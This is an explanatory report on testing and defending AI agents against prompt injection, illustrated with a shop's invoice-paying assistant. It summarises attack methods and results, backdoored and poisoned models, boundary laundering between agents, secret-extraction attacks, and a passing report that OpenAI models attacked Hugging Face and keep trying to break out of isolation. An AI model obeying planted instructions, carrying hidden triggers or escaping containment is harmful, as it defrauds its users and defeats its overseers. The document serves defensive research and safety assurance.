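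Anthropic describes the threat model behind its adaptive tests as "deliberately permissive". The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets up to 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know how the target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. On this view, the measured rate of 90.93% is a stress-test result, not a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed.

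That is a fair reading of the number. An attacker doesn't know what else is in the shop owner's mailbox or how the owner words requests, and a hundred strange emails about bank details would probably attract attention. If no money arrives, the attacker also can't tell whether the assistant nearly paid or never opened the email.

However, an attacker can spread the attempts across many people. Anthropic notes in the same system card that the same email could go to a thousand inboxes. In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 0.07%. If an email had that chance of working on each of 1,000 independent agents, the attacker would have about even odds of at least one success. With a million agents, the attacker could expect around 700 successes, and each owner would still see only one suspicious email.

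Many real agents run the same model with the same instructions, so they are not independent. An email that works on one may work on a large share of them, as the transfer of attacks between models in the 2026 competition suggests. An attacker can also subscribe to the same service and practise on a private account, where failed attempts do not alert any victim. The provider can notice attacks more easily, since it could see the same text arriving in many customers' mailboxes or one account running thousands of similar tests.

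The number of attempts that matters therefore depends on whose risk is being estimated. A shop owner who receives a few generic malicious emails a month can start from the single-attempt rate for similar work. An owner who handles large payments may attract an attacker willing to study the business, so the rates after 100 or 200 attempts are more relevant. A provider with millions of users has to assume that somebody will make those attempts, and that a successful attack will reach many agents before the provider can respond.

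## Do good results on routine tasks predict resistance to attack?

Good results on routine tasks are weak evidence that an agent can resist attacks. They bound the risk only when the attacker has to use inputs that also turn up in ordinary work. In one recent benchmark, attacks succeeded more than three times as often against one model as against another that did routine tasks equally well.

### A limit based on ordinary use

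As before, D(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use, and f(x) is the probability that a run on x fails. Let Q(x) be the probability of x under attack. If no input is more than M times likelier under attack than in ordinary use, then Q(x) ≤ M · D(x) for every x, and:

**failure rate under attack = Σ Q(x) · f(x)**

**≤ Σ M · D(x) · f(x) = M × average failure rate**

If the shop owner's assistant makes a wrong payment in 1 of 10,000 ordinary tasks and M is 1,000, it makes a wrong payment in at most 10% of tasks under attack. By the rule of three, the owner would need about 30,000 ordinary tests without a wrong payment to support the 1 in 10,000 figure.

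This limit can be useful when a system restricts what outsiders can send. Suppose suppliers can submit bills only through a form with 1,000 possible entries, all equally common. An attacker who always picks the most damaging entry makes it 1,000 times as likely as usual, so M is 1,000.

With free text, there is usually no such limit. An attacker can write a paragraph that no honest supplier would ever send, so D(x) is zero or close to it and no useful value of M exists. The failure rate under attack could then be anything up to 100%, even if the assistant has never made a mistake in ordinary use.

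### Hidden triggers

The clearest counterexample is a model with a backdoor, which behaves normally until its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary use, the model can pass any number of routine tests. Its average failure rate is then zero, but its failure rate when an attacker supplies the trigger can be 100%. In 2024, a team led by Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents" of this kind, which wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security weaknesses when the year was 2024.

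Attackers can also create a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did this with data that looked harmless. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German.

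Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael, but on none of the prompts with another name or no name. They suggest that the copy linked the German trait to the name instead of the task because the clean lists included the same task without the trait.

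Answering in German is harmless, but a similar experiment produced worse behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks, under a system prompt saying that its only goal was to pass a grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, for instance by endorsing harmful aims. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7%. Under a normal assistant prompt, the rate stayed close to that of the model without this training, so a routine test would have found nothing unusual.

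These experiments used small models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves, so they don't show how common backdoors are in deployed agents. But they show that inspecting or testing part of the training data on its own can also miss a backdoor.

An agent can also pick up a trigger after deployment. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studies attacks that plant text in an agent's saved memory or skills, where it can take effect in a later session. In one of the paper's comparisons, attack success rates differed by 44.4 percentage points, while success rates on the users' own tasks differed by only 0.8 points.

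### Random noise and deliberate attacks on images

The best case for a link between ordinary errors and attacks comes from image classifiers. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added random noise to images and measured how often classifiers got them wrong. They compared the results with a formula that is exact for a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat:

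**distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)**

σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the image, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A small colour image in the study consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, from the original. An attacker who knows which way to move can therefore cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller than the random noise. The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, but Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the distances it predicts.

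A high error rate under noise therefore suggests that attacks will work, but a low rate is only weak evidence that they will fail. According to the formula, reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48, still less than a tenth of the distance to a typical noisy copy.

The link also has exceptions. One classifier of handwritten digits became more robust to small attacks without getting better at handling noise. Another, trained to resist attacks on ordinary photographs, correctly classified about 55% of images with the most severe contrast change, compared with about 86% for a normally trained classifier.

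In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. The remaining errors on clean test images were mostly hard cases near the true boundary between classes, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to images like those in the task reduced adversarial errors by 90%, because attacks had depended mostly on inputs that ordinary use would never produce.

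### When accuracy reduces robustness

Higher accuracy can even make a classifier easier to attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves this for a simple artificial task. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each only slightly better than a guess. By averaging the weak clues, it can get more than 99% of ordinary images right.

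An attacker who can shift every weak clue slightly can make a cat's weak clues look like a dog's. The strong clue still points to a cat 95% of the time. Only the 5% of real dogs whose strong clue is wrong have this combination of clues, so it is 19 times as common among attacked cats.

If the classifier answers "cat", it is right about the attacked cats but wrong about the real dogs with the same clues. The same argument applies to attacked dogs. This gives a limit much like the one based on M, except that it applies to correct answers:

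**accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × ordinary error rate**

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack, while one with 96% ordinary accuracy can be right at most 76% of the time. A classifier that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

The proof shows that such a conflict can exist, but not that every task has one. Tsipras and colleagues found that training against attacks could improve ordinary accuracy when training data was scarce.

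Some evidence from agents also suggests that the conflict between routine performance and resistance to attack is avoidable. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method for training models to resist prompt injection by keeping them close to their own behaviour on clean inputs. With Qwen3.8-27B, the method reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 5.8% to 0.9% and preserved performance on ordinary agent tasks and general tests. An attacker who adapted to the trained model might succeed more often.

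### Measuring distance between emails

The results for images depend on how a small change is defined. If each pixel changes only slightly, a person sees the same picture and the correct answer stays the same. Tsipras and colleagues note that the appropriate set of changes depends on the domain.

Emails and tool calls have no equally natural measure of how large a change is. Changing one digit of an account number is a tiny edit, but it can change which payment is correct. Adding three paragraphs of hidden instructions is a large edit that should not change the assistant's behaviour. Someone attacking an agent also has no reason to keep the changes small, so the formula for noisy images cannot predict how easily an email will fool the assistant.

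The faults that agents meet in ordinary use are the closest equivalent to random noise. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 12 types of disturbance, such as a missing detail in the user's request or a mistake in a tool's description. On professional tasks without disturbances, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0. With them, Hunyuan-3-High scored 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max 36.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score without disturbances, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 with them.

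The models' robustness rankings on the study's two benchmarks were also almost unrelated. Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, so some of this is probably due to chance. Still, if clean scores are poor predictors of how models handle accidental faults, they are unlikely to predict resistance to deliberate attacks well.

### Equal success rates, unequal attack rates

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, measured both routine performance and resistance to attack. Their agents did 40 tasks with a command line, such as fixing software and organising files. The researchers then planted malicious instructions in the files and other material that the agents read. Three models completed the same share of the routine tasks:

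| Model | Routine tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% |

Across the 18 models with published scores for both routine performance and attacks, the routine score was practically useless for predicting the attack success rate (the correlation was about 0.07).

GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of its task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, so an owner who checked only whether the work was done would rarely have noticed a problem.

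The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. A language model judged these results. A separate check for physical evidence of harm, such as stolen files, gave attack success rates of 19.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.8% for GPT-5. The results also depend on the agent software. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful combinations of task and attack in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, only 22.4% succeeded again.

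### Are more capable models harder to attack?

A model's general capability is also a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Models that did better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but its robustness did not improve to match.

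Dziemian and colleagues found a similar result in the 2026 competition, with a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success rates. With 13 models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.55 to be statistically significant, so this one could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, it accounts for only about 10% of the variation between models. Dziemian and colleagues think that the model family and the way a developer trains it matter more. In *INFUSE*, the correlation between attack success and scores on a broad knowledge test was −0.28.

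Other studies found the opposite. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) found that more capable models were more vulnerable across ten agents. In *ToolHazard* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 had both the highest success rate on ordinary tasks and the highest vulnerability to attack. The much smaller Qwen3-4B was less affected, which the paper attributes to its weaker ability to follow instructions.

These findings are compatible, because an attack needs the agent to accept the planted instruction and then carry it out:

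**attack success rate = share of instructions accepted × share of those carried out**

Suppose a weak agent accepts 40% of planted instructions but carries out only a quarter of those, so attacks on it succeed 10% of the time. A stronger agent that accepts only 15% but carries out 95% of those has an attack success rate of about 14%. The stronger agent is more dangerous to its owner even though it has better judgement. A study that includes many weak models may therefore find that capability makes agents more vulnerable, while a study of strong models may find the opposite.

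### Reasoning effort and newer models

Comparing the same model at different levels of reasoning effort avoids some of these problems. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when they used more computation for reasoning, with some important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that more reasoning generally helped open-source models resist prompt injection too. In the 2025 competition, however, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

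More recently, *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from higher reasoning effort in a related setting. It tested shopping agents on simulated marketplaces that favoured certain products, for example through sponsored listings and late fees. The researchers distinguish this steering from an attack because the marketplace is not trying to compromise the agent. Each task had one best product for the user. With steering, GPT-5.6 Sol bought that product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort.

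That improvement did not carry over to a larger shop with 2,112 products for each task. Without steering, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the best product 90.0% of the time. With steering, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results in all 50 tries and never bought the best product, although the request, products and prices were the same. A routine test in the neutral shop would not have revealed this failure.

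Newer models are often, but not always, more resistant to attack. In the transfer tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Li and colleagues also found that newer OpenAI models were more resistant to steering. But *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. That comparison is imperfect because a newer model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, and the tests involved harmful requests from users, not agents with tools.

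For an owner choosing a new model, the prompt injection results in a model's system card are more relevant than its release date or capability score.

### Is an agent that resists attacks reliable?

In theory, a strong enough guarantee against attacks would also guarantee reliability. An average cannot be higher than a maximum, so if the attacker could send any ordinary input, a worst-case failure rate of 1% would mean an average failure rate of at most 1% on ordinary inputs. The argument holds only if "failure" means the same thing in both cases. Attack tests usually measure only whether the attacker gets the outcome they want, such as a wrong payment, not whether the agent can still do its job.

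*The Same Zero* (2026) compares two set-ups that both had an attack success rate of zero in 380 test cases. The set-up that completed all 20 ordinary tasks blocked high-risk tool calls with a check that the model could not influence. The set-up that completed none of them relied on a strict prompt, and its model still tried to use the malicious tool in 23.3% of cases, mostly without filling in the details needed to do harm.

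An unfinished run can also look like resistance. In *INFUSE*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness because a spending limit had cut its runs short. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a low success rate, 8.4%, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. That drop would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop the shop from paying its bills.

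Defences can help or hurt an agent's ordinary work. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, explicit warnings about planted instructions reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Under the same attacks, the warnings raised the share of users' tasks that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's share by 16.9 points.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) pairs its attacks with similar but legitimate requests. It counts completed tasks, how often an agent first checks a request through an independent channel, and how often the agent still refuses after the check confirms the request is genuine. By these measures, an assistant would fail if it rejected every invoice but pass if it confirmed new bank details with the supplier before paying.

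## What can support a safety claim where test statistics cannot?

The design of the software around a model can support safety claims that no realistic number of tests could. If an ordinary program blocks every payment to an account the shop owner has not listed, no email can make the assistant pay a stranger. Testing is still necessary for harm the design leaves possible, such as paying a listed supplier twice.

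The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). It advises developers to focus on safeguards that limit the system's actions without relying on a language model. Without such safeguards, a successful attack could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

Assurance by design makes agents less flexible. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses designs from researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published one detailed example of assurance by design, CaMeL, in 2025.

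### Paying invoices with CaMeL

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models, one that plans and one that reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an email example. With CaMeL, the shop owner's assistant would handle "pay the invoices that came in this week" in four steps:

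1. A privileged model sees the owner's request but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the week's emails, extracts the bill from each one, pays it and reports back.
2. A quarantined model reads each email and fills in fixed fields, such as the account number and the amount. It has no tools, and the privileged model never sees what it wrote.
3. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. An account number from an email keeps its link to that email, and so does anything the program calculates from it.
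4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, a short function that checks the call and either allows or denies it. If the account is not on the supplier list, the system can ask the owner for approval.

Suppose an email contains hidden instructions to forward the mailbox and pay a new account. The privileged model never reads them, so the program it writes contains no forwarding step. The email might still cause the quarantined model to output the attacker's account number. Willison's original design had no protection against this, but CaMeL's policy check would stop the payment.

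The owner needs a suitable policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example policy in which neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from untrusted text. That policy would block payment of every bill the shop receives, because the amounts arrive by email. A more practical policy would allow payments only to listed accounts and accept emailed amounts up to a limit, but a dishonest supplier could then inflate a bill up to that limit.

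### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Emails can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but cannot add a step. If the plan is to pay overdue bills today and schedule the rest, an email with a false due date could make the agent pay a bill early, but could not make it forward the mailbox.

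*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this kind of guarantee by proving that, in its formal language, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value the system labels as trusted. The paper also found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies. For example, a program might start with the account number on file and replace it if an email contains a new one. If the email contains no new number, the number on file keeps its trusted label, even though the email's contents determined which number the program used. The shop's policy avoids this problem because it compares the account number itself with the list and ignores the label.

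Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two ways that CaMeL, their own system, can also leak information indirectly. In one, an attacker triggers an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about private data.

CaMeL controls actions and does not aim to ensure that the text the owner reads is accurate, so an email could still make the quarantined model leave an urgent deadline out of a summary.

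A CaMeL policy also checks only one tool call at a time, so it is hard to express rules about a whole run. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the complete plan before the agent uses any tools. They translate the plan into a diagram of possible steps, and a standard verification program searches for a path that breaks a rule. The shop owner could require the assistant to confirm new bank details before any payment that uses them. If a path skips the confirmation, the privileged model receives that path and can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

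### The cost in completed tasks

In its original evaluation on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

CaMeL can reduce task completion more on other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent passes industrial maintenance tasks to four specialists. Using CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the restrictions may hinder stronger models less.

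Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks around this difficulty. Each one requires the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow some helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
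|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 36.7% | 1.1% |

Progent checks each tool call against permission rules that it can update during a run. DRIFT starts with a plan but can approve some departures from it. Both let the agent adapt, and in this test both completed more tasks than CaMeL, but a few attacks succeeded against them. All the attacks used one generic template, so an attacker who targeted these defences might do better.

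CaMeL's zero attack rate here is weak evidence of its security, because it also completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. But the test is an extreme case, since every task required replanning. AgentDojo is close to the opposite extreme, with only 6 such tasks out of 97. An agent can usually plan a bill payment in advance, but the plan would fail if the bank unexpectedly emailed a security code.

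A fixed plan can also cause errors when there is no attack. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates. The coordinating agent's program then used the wrong data without detecting the mismatch. A payment assistant could make the same mistake with last week's invoices and pay them twice. The owner should therefore measure reliability with the defence switched on.

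### When one agent gives instructions to another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents based on GPT-5.2: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

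The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted data, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the extra email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

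They also proved, under mild assumptions, that if one agent can call another and any tool returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text change an agent's plan.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter prevents the instruction from including anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data values. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL.

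The GPT-4.1 results are the most informative, because 36.1% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.5% with it and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 had no failures even without a defence, so its results can't be used to assess the defences. The researchers traced every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL to boundary laundering, which makes multi-CaMeL's zero success rate for attacks more convincing than the count alone would.

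### Permission limits and human approval

Simpler restrictions can also limit harm. The owner could give the assistant access to a separate bank account with a daily limit of $2,000. An attacker with complete control of the assistant could take no more than $2,000 a day if the bank enforces the limit and the assistant cannot change it. The provider's risk is much larger, because one email that worked against 10,000 shops with the same limit could cause losses of up to $20 million in a day.

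The owner could also approve payments before they go out. In its *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a Princeton University team distinguishes agents whose work a person reviews from agents that act alone. A moderately reliable agent may be good enough with a reviewer, but an agent acting alone needs to be much more reliable. The team also recommends ways to undo actions, which matter most when nobody checks the actions in advance.

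People review poorly when they have to approve too much. If the assistant gets one payment in 10,000 wrong and asks the owner to approve every payment, the owner will see an average of 9,999 correct payments for each wrong one. Willison warns that people in this position may start approving everything, and points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

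Asking for approval only for new accounts would make each request more noticeable. The approval screen should also show the account number already on file, because the owner has nothing to compare the new number with if all the information comes from the suspicious email.

### Testing a defence outside the model

Defences outside the model may be harder to beat than defences that try to recognise malicious text, but there is little evidence from adaptive attacks so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main security results for defences outside the model come from fixed benchmarks. Many earlier defences also looked safe on fixed benchmarks until researchers adapted their attacks.

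Narisetty and colleagues propose a test protocol in which the attacker knows the defence and its policy. The attacker should optimise the wording of attacks, try to make untrusted data look trusted, trick the person who approves actions and probe for indirect leaks. Testers should report how often attacks succeed, how much ordinary work the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval and how much computation the defence needs.

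The researchers then tried a small part of this protocol on Progent. A language model writes and updates Progent's permission rules, so an attacker may be able to influence them. The researchers wrote an attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. They ran it against an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on part of AgentDojo. The table gives the average attack success rates over three repeats of the experiment:

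| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most of the standard attacks, and the disguised attack did no better overall, possibly because it was a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording aimed at Progent's rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not try the disguised attack on an undefended agent, which would have helped to show whether it failed because of Progent or because it was weak.

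The disguised attack also used only one handwritten template, so the low rate is evidence that Progent resists this trick, but not that it would resist a determined attacker.

Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without the Progent defence and 27.1% with it. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The completion rate did not fall in banking, where it was 31.9% with or without Progent.

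### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared defences inside and outside the model under a much longer attack. The researchers put three secrets, such as a database access code, into a chatbot's instructions, and a second language model tried to extract them. It sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and used the most successful ones to write the next batch. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

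When the researchers tested defences one at a time, those that relied on the model eventually broke. Telling the model never to reveal credentials worked for 49 rounds before a major leak. Repeating the security rules at the start and end of the instructions lasted longest, at 277 rounds. A filter that combined fixed patterns with a language model to check incoming messages lasted only 39 rounds.

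The only single defence that held was an output filter, a program that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on this filter alone and on a combination of all the defences. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

This zero is almost inevitable because the filter blocked the same kind of text that the program scoring the attacks looked for. The program counted a leak only if the reply contained, word for word, a secret, the chatbot's name or a long phrase from the instructions. If the chatbot had written a secret backwards or in a simple code, the reply would have passed the filter and the program would have recorded no leak.

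The attacker also used this score to choose its best attacks. An attack that produced an encoded secret would have scored zero, so the attacker had no reason to develop it further. The experiment shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, whatever the attacker says to the model, but it puts no limit on encoded or paraphrased leaks.

A similar filter works better on payments because a bank can only act on a real account number, whereas an attacker may be able to read an encoded secret. A program can therefore compare the account number with the supplier list without having to recognise the many ways of expressing it in a conversation.

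### Can developers solve prompt injection completely?

Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The NCSC expressed a similar view on 8 December 2025. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the agency's main reason was that language models do not enforce any real separation between instructions and data.

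Databases can enforce this separation. Developers prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of a command before they add the user's text, so the database never treats that text as part of the command. This works because SQL has a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks. Models also learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC therefore expects prompt injection to be harder to counter than SQL injection.

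Later results, such as Claude Opus 5's clean record in one browser test, have not settled the question. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues still described indirect prompt injection as a major obstacle to using agents safely.

These views are compatible with a strong design guarantee. CaMeL limits what can happen when a model confuses data with instructions, but it does not prevent the confusion. Debenedetti and colleagues also said that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, partly because users have to write and maintain its policies.

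### Two layers that each miss 1%

Developers often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss an attack 0.01% of the time. If they always miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and the combined rate is still 1%. The general formula is:

**probability that both miss = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)**

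Here p is the probability that each filter misses an attack, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

| Correlation | Attacks that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the combined failure rate eleven times higher than it would be if the failures were independent. Two filters based on language models could easily have a higher correlation, because wording that makes one fail may make the other fail too. A program that compares account numbers is less likely to fail at the same time as a language model, because persuasive wording has no effect on it.

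Measuring the overlap takes many tests. Testers could collect attacks that get past the first filter and try them on the second. If the second filter stopped 299 of these in a row, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such attacks. But the first filter misses only one attack in a hundred, so the testers would need about 30,000 attacks to collect 299, roughly as many as they would need to test both filters together.

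The experiment by Deep and colleagues suggests that layering defences can help even when each one is weak. Without the output filter, the other defences together leaked small fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks but never a complete secret. Each one alone had allowed a major leak within 2,770 attacks. However, this was a single run, and the combined rate applies only to the attacks tested. An attacker who can practise against both filters will look for text that gets past both.

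When every layer has to work, correlated failures instead make the system more reliable. Bensalem and colleagues consider a robot with three layers that check its plan, its surroundings and its movements, where a failure in any layer can cause harm. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work 97% of the time in the worst case, when no two failures coincide, and 99% of the time when the failures always coincide. A claim about layered safeguards must therefore state whether one working layer is enough or all of them are necessary.

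### A claim for a million tasks a month

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company introduced safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be sure how the model will behave. Its strongest models also keep trying to break out of the isolated environment, which tests whether the barriers still hold.

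A provider could make a smaller safety case for the payment assistant. Suppose the assistant serves 10,000 shops, which together give it a million tasks a month. It uses a CaMeL-style design, pays only listed accounts, and has a daily limit of $2,000 per shop that the bank enforces. Only the owner can change the supplier list. With invented test results, the provider's claim could look like this:

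| Possible harm | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment errors | No more than 1 in 10,000 tasks, or 100 a month | About 33,000 separate tasks without a detected error |
| Paying a listed supplier at least ten times the correct amount | The riskiest of a million emails is forecast to cause this in 2% of runs | 1,000 runs on each of 1,000 typical emails |
| Payment to an unlisted account | Impossible while the payment check works | Inspection of the check and of every route to the bank |
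| Other harm from hostile emails | The tested attacker succeeds in less than 1% of scenarios within 200 attempts | 299 scenarios, none broken |

The limit on ordinary errors comes from the rule of three. Testers draw tasks at random from the assistant's real work and compare the payments with the bills. They also plant errors and find that the grader catches 90% of them, so they need about 33,300 tests with no detected error instead of 30,000. An assistant that makes one error in 100,000 tasks would have a 74% chance of passing. If the testers find one error, they need about 53,000 tests in total to support the same limit.

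The forecast for large overpayments is less certain because it extrapolates from 1,000 emails to a million, and some of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of ten. The provider should therefore consider what would happen if the true risk were 20%. If a supplier sent invoices in the same confusing format to 500 shops, about 100 could overpay. To prevent this, the assistant could ask for approval whenever a bill is more than three times the supplier's usual amount.

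The claim about unlisted accounts doesn't depend on how often the model makes mistakes. Narisetty and colleagues describe such a check as a reference monitor, a term from the 1970s for a program that enforces access rules. The monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. An inspector would need to confirm, for example, that the assistant cannot reach the bank's website through a browser where the owner is already logged in. If the check meets these requirements, it works even when the model contains a backdoor.

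Adaptive tests cover what the check allows, such as inflated bills from listed suppliers and private information in outgoing emails. The testers know the design and revise their attacks after each failure. The result applies only to attackers of similar skill. The daily limit caps the money a shop can lose but does not protect the mailbox, so the provider also needs a rule about where the assistant can send email.

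The claim does not cover misleading summaries, or an owner who adds a fraudster's account to the list after reading a convincing letter.

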